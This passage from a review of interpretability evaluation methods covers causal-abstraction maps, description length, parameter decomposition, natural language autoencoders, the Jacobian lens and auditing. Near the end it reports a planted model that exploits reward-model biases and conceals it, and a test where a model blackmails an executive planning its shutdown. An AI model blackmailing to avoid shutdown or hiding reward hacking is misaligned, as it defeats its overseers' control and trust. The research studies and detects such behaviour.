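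The map is also a human choice, and the test becomes uninformative if any map is allowed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can then be mapped to any algorithm. If every input produces a different activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input and look up what the algorithm would have computed, so the match comes from the map rather than the network. They confirmed this on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. On the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple, the models' responses to interventions matched the algorithm 100% of the time when the map was flexible.

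Allowing only linear maps blocks this trick. But it also assumes that models store their variables linearly, and a linear map can't read the colour of a disc in Othello. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled compromise between linear and unrestricted maps. They found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, so one possible score is how much simpler the map can be for the trained network than for a random one.

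### Description length

Lookup tables and overly flexible maps are bad explanations because they are so large. *Description length* turns this into a score by counting the bits needed to send the activations to someone else. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code. The sender transmits the dictionary once. After that, the sender only has to say which units are active on each token and how strongly. With $D$ units in the dictionary, $L$ active units and $b$ bits for each strength, a token costs at most about

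$$L\,(b + \log_2 D)$$

For one SAE trained on GPT-2, $L$ is 65 and $D$ is 25,000. With 7 bits per strength, each token takes about 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 numbers directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits.

We can see how this deals with memorising by comparing the SAE with a dictionary that has one unit for each token in a million-token dataset. We assume that each entry of a direction also takes 7 bits.

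| | SAE | Memorising dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 25,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Active units per token | 65 | 1 |
| Bits per token for the active units | 1,405 | 27 |
| Bits per token for the dictionary | 134 | 5,376 |
| Total bits per token | 1,539 | 5,403 |

The memorising dictionary gives a much shorter description than the alternatives if one counts only the active units, but a much longer one if one also counts the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out of their figures for GPT-2 because it adds a negligible number of bits per token in a large dataset. That is reasonable for a dictionary of fixed size but not for one that grows with the data. Their own memorising dictionary has a unit for every possible text of 128 tokens. They report its description length as 13,993 bits per token, although their formula gives about 2,006. The SAE's description is shorter than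 either figure, but the comparison is unfair because the SAE reproduces only 93% of the variance, while the alternatives reproduce all of it.

Description length can also correct some faults of the sparsity penalty. Suppose that two properties each occur half the time, independently of each other. An SAE can represent them with two units, or with three units for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". The three units are sparser, with 0.75 active on average instead of 1. But a unit that is active with probability $p$ costs

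$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, so the two units cost 2 bits and the three cost 2.43. Now suppose that the properties nearly always go together, with both present 45% of the time and each alone 5% of the time. The three units then cost only 1.57 bits, and a separate unit for the combination is worthwhile. On images of handwritten digits, the SAE with the shortest description had units that looked like pen strokes, while units in much sparser SAEs looked like whole digits from the dataset.

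This score doesn't directly favor human concepts, because a unit without a name takes no more bits to send than one with a name, but it does favor common features. Adding a direction to the GPT-2 dictionary takes 5,376 bits, so a direction that saves ten bits each time it is active must be active at least 538 times to reduce the total. People are more likely to have names for common features, so a method that drops rare features to save bits may lose mostly unnamed ones.

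The researcher must also decide how much error to tolerate and which code to use. Ayonrinde and colleagues want a code whose units people can understand one at a time, a requirement that comes from human limitations. Every code favors some forms of feature over others. For example, a code that allows circles might describe the days of the week more briefly than one that only adds up directions.

### Splitting the weights into parts

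*Parameter decomposition* applies both compression and intervention to a network's weights. It tries to split the weights into simple parts that add up to the original, so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), an early version, estimates which parts matter most for each input and trains those parts to reproduce the network's output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) shrinks the less important parts by random amounts during training. Bushnaq and colleagues extended this approach to a complete language model with 67 million parameters.

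They write each weight matrix as approximately

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each part measures how far the activation points along one direction, $v_c$, and writes the result along another, $u_c$. A separate network estimates each part's importance for each token, from 0 to 1. During training, a part with importance 1 has to stay, and a part with importance 0 may shrink by any amount. The model's output should stay the same however much the unimportant parts shrink. The method tests this with random amounts and by searching for the combination that changes the output most.

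Without further conditions, the whole network could count as a single part, which would reproduce every output but explain nothing. To prevent this, each part can read from only one direction and write to only one, and training penalises parts that are necessary for the model's output on many inputs.

A lookup table could pass a test that removes every unimportant part at once. For each training input, one could invent a part that produces the right output by itself, and call all the other parts unimportant for that input. The lookup table fails when a test leaves some of the unimportant parts in, because the parts invented for other inputs then disrupt the output. Removing parts in every combination also exposes pairs that cancel each other out. Removing both parts changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both have to count as important.

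The model needed an average of 205 parts per token, about 2% of those in use, but the decomposition is far from exact. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the loss of 2.84 quoted earlier after shrinking the unimportant parts by random amounts. When they kept only the important parts, the loss was 2.94 to 3.02, a level the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training. They also searched for combinations of the unimportant parts that would damage the output. A short search found one that changed the model's predictions moderately, by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.83. A search sixteen times as long found one that raised the divergence to 40, which shows that some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts can ruin the output.

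Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to withstand every such search, because an adversary can add up small amounts of noise from many inactive parts. They suggest requiring only enough robustness for the changes people expect to make to a model. They also say they have no principled measure of how simple a part is. So people have to choose how to measure simplicity and how much faithfulness to require, although neither choice refers to a list of concepts.

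### Proofs of performance

The *compact proofs* method scores an explanation by what it helps someone prove about the model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the models pay more attention to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. They used this explanation to write programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum for a model's accuracy. Each program uses the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

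| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Use the division of the model into three paths | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

Trying every input requires no understanding, so it corresponds to copying the whole network. It gives the best guarantee but takes about four million times as much computation as the proof in the second row. At the other extreme, a proof that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation. An explanation does well only if it guarantees high accuracy with little computation, and researchers have to decide how to trade the strength of the guarantee against the amount of computation.

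The components in the explanation don't need names, because the program only does arithmetic with them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for evaluating any explanation of a model's mechanism, whichever method produced it. But people still choose the measure of performance and the inputs it covers. Gross and colleagues used accuracy on inputs that were all equally likely. A model that writes essays has no such obvious measure, and under a guarantee about accuracy, an explanation would get no credit for describing a feature that affects only the model's style.

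The method also handles apparent noise poorly. Small unexplained effects are harmless on average, but a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues consider this a central obstacle. The drop from 95% to 70% happened in a one-layer model that the researchers understood well. In a model with many layers, the guarantee could fall to almost nothing even if the explanation were largely right.

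### Whether a method gives the same answer twice

If a method's components belong to the network, the researcher's incidental choices, such as the size of the dictionary, shouldn't change them much. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that larger SAEs split features into finer versions, sometimes with dozens of units for the letter "P" in different contexts. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the same effect in transcoders by comparing a dictionary of about 4,000 units with one of about 32,000. They counted two units as a match if their output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In one design, 57% of the units in the smaller dictionary had more than one match in the larger.

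Transcoders therefore don't give one definitive list of units for a network, and the SAE results suggest the same for SAEs. Parameter decomposition was more stable. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the baseline, the model always used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them. Only 2.7% of the parts in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest.

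The random starting point of an SAE's training is another incidental choice. An unlabeled unit that appears in only one of two SAEs may still be part of something real, such as a curve that each SAE divides differently. Researchers could compare groups of units rather than single units, or check whether one SAE's units can predict the other's.

Agreement alone is also weak evidence. A method that always returned the network's individual neurons would agree with itself perfectly. SAEs with a unit for each common word could agree closely too, even on a network with random weights, because the words come from the text. Repeated discovery of a component should count in its favour only if the component is missing from the random network and passes an intervention test.

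Repeated training also helps when a method is meant to discover whole categories. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, developed an early method of this kind, called *latent subclass learning*. They trained a probe on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a phrase names an entity (a person, place, date and so on). An ordinary probe gives each phrase one score. Theirs gives it 32 scores, $s_1$ to $s_{32}$, and combines them into a single probability of "yes":

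$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{\sum_i e^{s_i}}{1 + \sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

The probe assigns the phrase to whichever of 32 classes has the highest score. No one defines the classes in advance, so the probe can answer the question using whatever division of the phrases the activations make easy.

The probe could also put every phrase in the same class. Michael and colleagues therefore added one penalty for using few classes overall and another for spreading a single phrase's probability across several classes. With both penalties, a probe on the language model BERT used the equivalent of 7.0 equally common classes, compared with 2.9 without them and 9.7 in the human annotations. Its accuracy on the yes-or-no question fell from 96% to 88%.

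Some of the classes were close to familiar categories. An older model, ELMo, had a clear class for people, and BERT had one for dates. But the annotators had separated ordinary numbers such as "three" from ordinal numbers such as "third", while both models grouped ordinary numbers up to about seven with the ordinals and put larger numbers elsewhere. On another task, about the roles that phrases play in a sentence, the models made finer distinctions than the annotators.

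An arbitrary division into classes of equal size would satisfy both penalties. Michael and colleagues guarded against this by training each probe five times and selecting the run that agreed best with the others. The main patterns appeared in every run.

People still chose the yes-or-no question, which determines where the method searches. The penalty for using few classes also favours classes of similar size, so it works against rare categories. Michael and colleagues set the strength of the penalties by how well the resulting classes matched the human annotations, which gave familiar categories an advantage. The split between small and large numbers emerged anyway, though anyone can understand that distinction once someone points it out.

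## Translating and teaching a model's concepts

An intervention can show that one of method B's unnamed components affects the output, but not what the component represents. To find that out, someone has to describe the component in words or learn it from examples. Tests of this kind need a human reader, but nobody has to list the concepts beforehand.

### Turning activations into text and back

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a method that scores a description by how well the activation can be rebuilt from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model they want to study. One copy, the *verbalizer*, receives an activation $h$ and writes a text of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the *reconstructor*, reads only this text and produces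 an estimate $\hat{h}$ of the activation. Together they form a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). Its score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation, so an NLA that always output the average would score 0, and one that rebuilt every activation perfectly would score 1. The reconstructor learns to reduce the error directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes several texts for an activation and becomes more likely to write the kind that led to smaller errors.

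The score doesn't measure whether the text is readable, and in some early runs the text degenerated into garble while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads the original passage and lists what a language model would probably be attending to at that point. This training alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. During the reinforcement stage, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from its initial way of writing. The finished NLAs score 0.6 to 0.8.

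The summaries and the penalty both reintroduce human concepts. The summaries describe grammar, genre, subject and likely next words in ordinary English, and the penalty keeps the verbalizer close to that style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. Reinforcement can reward only texts that the verbalizer produces, so training will probably never discover a long and unusual description of an unfamiliar feature.

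The texts have some connection to what the model does next. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the verbalizer's text suggested that the model planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers edited the text to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with a rhyme that fitted the edit, such as "mouse" or "house".

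### Useful texts with false details

NLAs also *confabulate*, meaning that their explanations present false details as fact. The verbalizer's explanation for a passage about Korean history included a reference to a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several nearby positions.

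Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split each NLA's text into claims, checked them against the passage, and judged 76 to 93% of them to be unsupported or contradicted. Yet when a judge saw only the NLA's text and had to pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates, it was right 97 to 99% of the time. Both results are possible because a text can get details wrong and still convey what the passage is about. In one example, the passage gave the real name behind a stage name, and the verbalizer offered three wrong names, but its text still conveyed that the passage was about somebody's real name.

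More training may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

The judge compared the claims only with the passage, so these figures aren't error rates for claims about the activation. For example, the claim "The model plans to rhyme with 'rabbit'" doesn't appear in the first line of the couplet, so the judge could mark it as unsupported even if it was true. A correct description of an unfamiliar feature could fail the check for the same reason.

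### What the reconstruction score leaves open

A verbalizer can score only 0.7 even when English can express everything the model represents. Suppose that an activation is the sum of 100 independent and equally strong features, all with ordinary names, and that the verbalizer has room to mention 70 of them. The best possible score is then 0.7. The score also depends on training. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, a day and a half of reinforcement learning raised it from 0.38 to 0.71, which removed more than half of the missing share. The missing share therefore can't be taken as the fraction of a model's content that English cannot express.

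A high score doesn't rule out alien representations either. If the text conveyed 99 of the 100 features and the last one could not be put into words, the score would be 0.99, even if the model relied on that feature for its most important decisions.

The score can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, which we can picture as arrows of length 1 pointing north, south, east and west. A text that says "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. However, the reconstructor has to answer with a single arrow. If it answers "east", it is exactly right half the time and off by a distance of 2 the other half, so its average squared error is $(0 + 4)/2 = 2$. Without the text, the average for the same answer is $(0 + 4 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2$. In general, the smallest achievable error for a text $z$ is

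$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mathbb{E}[h \mid z] \rVert$$

which depends only on the average of the activations that fit the text. Lek and colleagues therefore also give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and ask it to remove the noise. If the noisy arrow points northeast, "east or west" settles the question. NLAs trained this way kept much of the gain in usefulness, with less growth in confabulation.

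Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't prove that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation but still wrongly explain what the activation does. For example, if the verbalizer wrote "medieval history" whenever the activation was about tax law, and the reconstructor had learned to map that phrase back to the tax law activation, the reconstruction score would be high even though the phrase would mislead every reader.

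Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score dropped only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording but weaker evidence against a consistent shift in meaning. A reconstructor that had learned to associate "medieval history" with tax law would probably treat "the Middle Ages" the same way. Such a large shift is unlikely because the verbalizer started out writing readable text, but smaller ones seem to occur. Deleting false claims related to the passage worsened the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims did. The name of the wrong Korean chronicle, for example, may help the reconstructor simply because it points to Korean history.

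*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes testing claims one at a time by reversing each in the text and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes. This test shows whether the reconstructor uses a claim, but not whether the claim is true. In one case the paper describes, the reconstruction depended on the wording of a false statement. Researchers still have to check each claim's predictions about the model's behaviour.

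### The Jacobian lens

An NLA needs two additional language models, either of which might add information of its own. The *Jacobian lens* needs only the model under study to read words from an activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, introduces the lens as a way to find what a model is ready to output, even if the model never outputs it.

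The lens measures how a small change to an activation at layer $\ell$ would affect the model's last layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. It averages this effect over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by the matrix $J_\ell$ gives the activation's average effect on the last layer, and the model's own output step turns this into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model output. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the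 one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

The lens gives each token its own direction. The *J-space* consists of the activations that can be built from positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of the model's activations never accounted for more than 10% of their variance, but it had a large effect on what the model reported. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They split the model's representation of the concept into a J-space part, which held about 6 or 7% of the variance, and the remainder. When they swapped the J-space part for that of another sport, the new sport was among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. An NLA's score weights each feature by its variance, so an NLA could miss most of what matters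 for the model's reports and still score high.

The remaining 90% or more doesn't consist mostly of concepts unfamiliar to humans. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 answered questions about a Spanish passage. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed the author it named from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, it continued a text whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its lines in the right place while the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and changing them changed the answer. The language of a text and the length of a line are both familiar concepts, and the model used them outside the J-space because the task was routine.

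The lens also has a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. That list is much longer than a benchmark's, and nobody chose it to test interpretability methods, but it contains mostly words and pieces of words that people write. Even "prompt injection" appears only as two separate tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of reading to phrases by deriving a direction for each candidate phrase and comparing it with the activation, but someone or something must still propose the phrases. At some positions, the highest-scoring tokens make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or something they fail to recognise.

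### Coining a new word

If a concept has no word, researchers can create one. Hewitt and colleagues add a new token to a language model's vocabulary and train only its embedding. They put the new word into prompts, such as a recipe request with an instruction that uses it. For each prompt they supply a preferred response and a rejected one, and training adjusts the embedding until the word makes the preferred kind more likely. Because the model's original weights stay fixed, it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

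The first two new words are each meant to teach the model a human concept. One replaces "ensure" in requests for responses of a given length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Without it, the Gemma model never met the length requirements, and with it many more responses did. The other word is used to request variety. Without the second word, when Gemma guessed a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen target. Random guessing would succeed 69% of the time after ten guesses. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

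A third word conveys a concept in the other direction, from the model to people. Gemma rated its own responses, and the word was trained to stand for the ones it rated highly. Gemma's average rating was 3.8 out of 5 when it was prompted for responses that were "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 when it was prompted for "extremely not" good ones. Given the second prompt, Gemma refused to give a recipe for tiramisu, which fits its tendency to rate its own refusals poorly. The difference in ratings is small, but nobody had to describe what Gemma considers good. Researchers could also train a word for one of method B's unnamed components, using responses that activate the component strongly and responses that don't.

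Hewitt and colleagues answer the objection that larger models will come to share our concepts anyway by arguing that models with superhuman abilities will probably widen the gap. This is plausible but doesn't follow from ability alone, since a program can also outperform people by applying familiar concepts more accurately or searching further ahead. Others would prefer a complete map of a model's circuits, or an exact account with no simplification. Hewitt and colleagues reply that mapping every connection in a worm's nervous system did not give biologists an understanding of the worm, and that a useful word has to leave out detail. That is a good reason to want words as well as circuits, but a word can't replace a circuit in explaining how a model computes something.

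In a follow-up, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked a model what its new words meant. They then tested the answers with *plug-in evaluation*, which replaces the new word in a prompt with the model's description of it and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. If $x$ is the measured behaviour, the score is

$$\frac{x - x_{\text{base}}}{x_{\text{training}} - x_{\text{base}}}$$

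where $x_{\text{base}}$ is the model's usual behaviour and $x_{\text{training}}$ is the behaviour in the examples that taught the word. Across seven simple concepts, the new words averaged 92%. Long descriptions, which another model compiled from the first model's answers to a questionnaire, averaged 83%. The best single synonym for each word averaged only 39%.

Some of the synonyms worked for no reason that people could see. Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant "in a single sentence". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, a score of 65% given that the training examples averaged 1.2. The same request cut the median response from Gemini, a different model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. "Lack" passes a test of its effect on models, but a person who read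 it as a definition would learn almost nothing about the concept.

Long descriptions can also fail in a less obvious way, by strongly affecting the measured behaviour while describing a different and broader concept. One of the new words stood for incorrect answers. Its description scored 127%, meaning that it made the answers even worse than the training examples, but it also called for random strings of characters, misspellings and refusals.

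The new words can also stand for concepts that nobody has described. One stood for responses that a stronger Gemini model would consider more probable than Gemma's usual ones. Prompts with this word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts that contained five examples instead. So Gemma could use a distinction that the researchers had defined only by reference to another model. They didn't test whether people could learn it too.

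### Learning a category without naming it

*Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) tested people on the categories that image networks form. It calls a category *learnable* if people can sort new cases correctly after seeing examples, and *describable* if they can do so after reading a short description.

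Researchers took two networks trained without labels, SeLa and MoCo, and used each to divide a large collection of images into 3,000 groups. Participants saw ten images from a group and chose which of two new images belonged to it. Guessing succeeds 50% of the time. To test whether a group could be described in words, the researchers replaced the ten images with a written description and kept the same two choices.

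They also measured how well each group matched ImageNet, a dataset in which people had sorted the images under 1,000 labels. If $H$ is the entropy of the labels within a group, the group's *purity* is

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log 1000}$$

A group whose images all have the same label has a purity of 1. A purity of 0.5 is what a group would have if it were spread evenly over about 32 labels. The results for MoCo were:

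| Purity | Correct after examples | Correct after examples, similar alternative | Correct after a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 89.8% | 56.8% | 78.3% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 96.5% | 62.5% | 96.5% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100.0% | 63.5% | 98.0% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 99.2% | 74.8% | 98.5% |

People learned groups with a purity of 0.5 to 0.6 almost perfectly, although no single ImageNet label fits them. These groups would have scored poorly on a test that compared them with the labels. Even a group that matches a label well can capture a distinction that the label lacks. SeLa had separate groups for indoor and beach volleyball, which share one ImageNet label.

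In the least pure groups, examples worked better than descriptions. Part of the gap came from poor descriptions, since descriptions written by a program raised accuracy from 78.3% to 83.7%. The rest could mean that people had learned something they couldn't put into words. In SeLa's least pure groups, descriptions worked better, and people scored 84.2% after a description and 71.8% after examples. Some of these groups consisted of blurry or grainy images, which the description "low quality photo" conveyed more clearly than ten examples did.

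In the middle column, where the wrong image came from the most similar group instead of a random one, accuracy fell to between 57% and 75%. People had learned the general theme of a group but often not exactly which images the network put in it. Laina and colleagues suggest that the networks may have split natural categories into too many pieces. Either way, a test with random alternatives can't detect when a person's concept is close to the model's but not the same.

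Researchers could use the same procedure for method B's components, with passages of text instead of images and with similar passages as the wrong choices:

| Can people sort new cases after examples? | Can they do so after a description? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A familiar concept, or an unnamed feature that is easy to describe |
| Yes | No | A feature that people can learn but that is hard to put into words |
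| No | Yes | A simple rule that is hard to notice, such as one about the letters in the first and fifteenth words |
| No | No | Noise, a fragment of something else, or an alien representation |

Auto-interpretability scores give full credit only for components that pass the test in the second column. Intruder detection needs no description, but it would miss the rule about letters. With both tests, B would get credit for components in any of the first three rows. If a component is in the last row, researchers could still check whether it is noise by intervening on it and training a student network on the same examples.

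The result depends on who takes the test and how long they study. Ten images are enough to learn "beach volleyball", while chess grandmasters needed carefully chosen puzzles to learn some of AlphaZero's concepts. A low score might only mean that the participants needed more practice.

### Reports that nobody can check

Sorting tests work because researchers know which passages activate a component. People often want a translation for a harder purpose, which is to get information about the world that the model has and they don't. In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu named this problem *eliciting latent knowledge* and asked how to train a model to report such information, regardless of how training has shaped its internal concepts.

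In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difficulty using a model that judges whether code is correct. An engineer checks its answers during training and never makes a mistake. The model could learn to report whether the code is correct or to report what the engineer would conclude. Both approaches would get a perfect score in training. They give different answers only when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where people most need the model's help.

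Suppose a researcher tests two such reporters on 1,000 programs that the engineer can judge reliably, and both get every one right. Testing them on another 1,000 programs of the same kind won't distinguish them, because a reporter that says what a human would believe correctly answers every question that humans can check.

Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this. Training may produce a model that imitates the evaluator if the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, and the training method doesn't favor any of the models that do equally well in training. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, every fully capable model will imitate the evaluator. The theorem shows that this kind of training can't guarantee an honest model, not that honest models are rare. It doesn't cover methods that use a model's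 activations as well as its answers.

An NLA's verbalizer is rewarded for text from which an activation can be rebuilt, whether or not people find that text convincing. But the verbalizer starts by imitating summaries of what a model would plausibly be thinking, which is close to what a human reader would believe. Researchers also check the finished texts mainly against facts they can verify, such as what a passage mentions. A verbalizer might get those facts right and still give a merely plausible account of everything else.

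The proof assumes that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables and disagree only about the values of those variables. Friedl and colleagues explicitly set aside *ontology mismatch*, the case in which the model and its developers use different concepts. The difficulty they prove therefore remains even when every concept has an agreed name. If a feature is unnamed, people can't even ask the question, because they have no word for the variable. If the feature is a natural latent variable, people who make the same predictions as the model could in principle express it, but training might still select a reporter that doesn't express it.

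### Auditing as a test of usefulness

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by testing whether a method helps someone discover a fact that only the test's designers know. In an *auditing task*, developers deliberately give a model a hidden flaw, and an investigator has to find it. A method that only repeats what the investigator already believes won't help.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training had taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. AI agents then investigated the model and succeeded if they discovered that it knew its odd habits exploited known biases in reward models.

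Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the model's training data. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the task, because their units picked out single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. When the agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the invented documents, a plain search worked well and an NLA didn't help further. When the agents could also search the data from later stages, they mostly looked there, and an NLA raised their success rate. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agents found.

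This is good evidence that NLAs are useful, but weaker evidence that their texts describe activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained information about the Oxford study. Its mention of the study might have come from those weights rather than from the activation. The difference doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to find the flaw. To find out where the mention came from, researchers could give the same verbalizer activations from a version of the model without the flaw and count how often it still mentioned biased reward models.

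A real audit provides a different kind of evidence, because nobody had planted the answer. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's texts referred to Russian long before the reply began, and in one case before any obvious clue in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

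The Jacobian lens has also been useful in safety tests. In one, Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. As the model read the scenario, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but did so in 13 when the researchers removed the directions for these words. They don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch misbehaviour, because well-practised behaviour might bypass it, as counting characters does.

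Each of these findings can be stated in one English sentence, and so can the planted flaw, which people designed and wrote documents about. Auditing tasks therefore measure how well a method reveals facts that people don't know but can easily understand. A harder task could use a secret without a name, such as the eight-state variable that Jerpelea hid in ordinary-looking text. The investigator would have to predict the model's choice of words in new documents. A method could then get credit for revealing the variable even if nobody could describe it.
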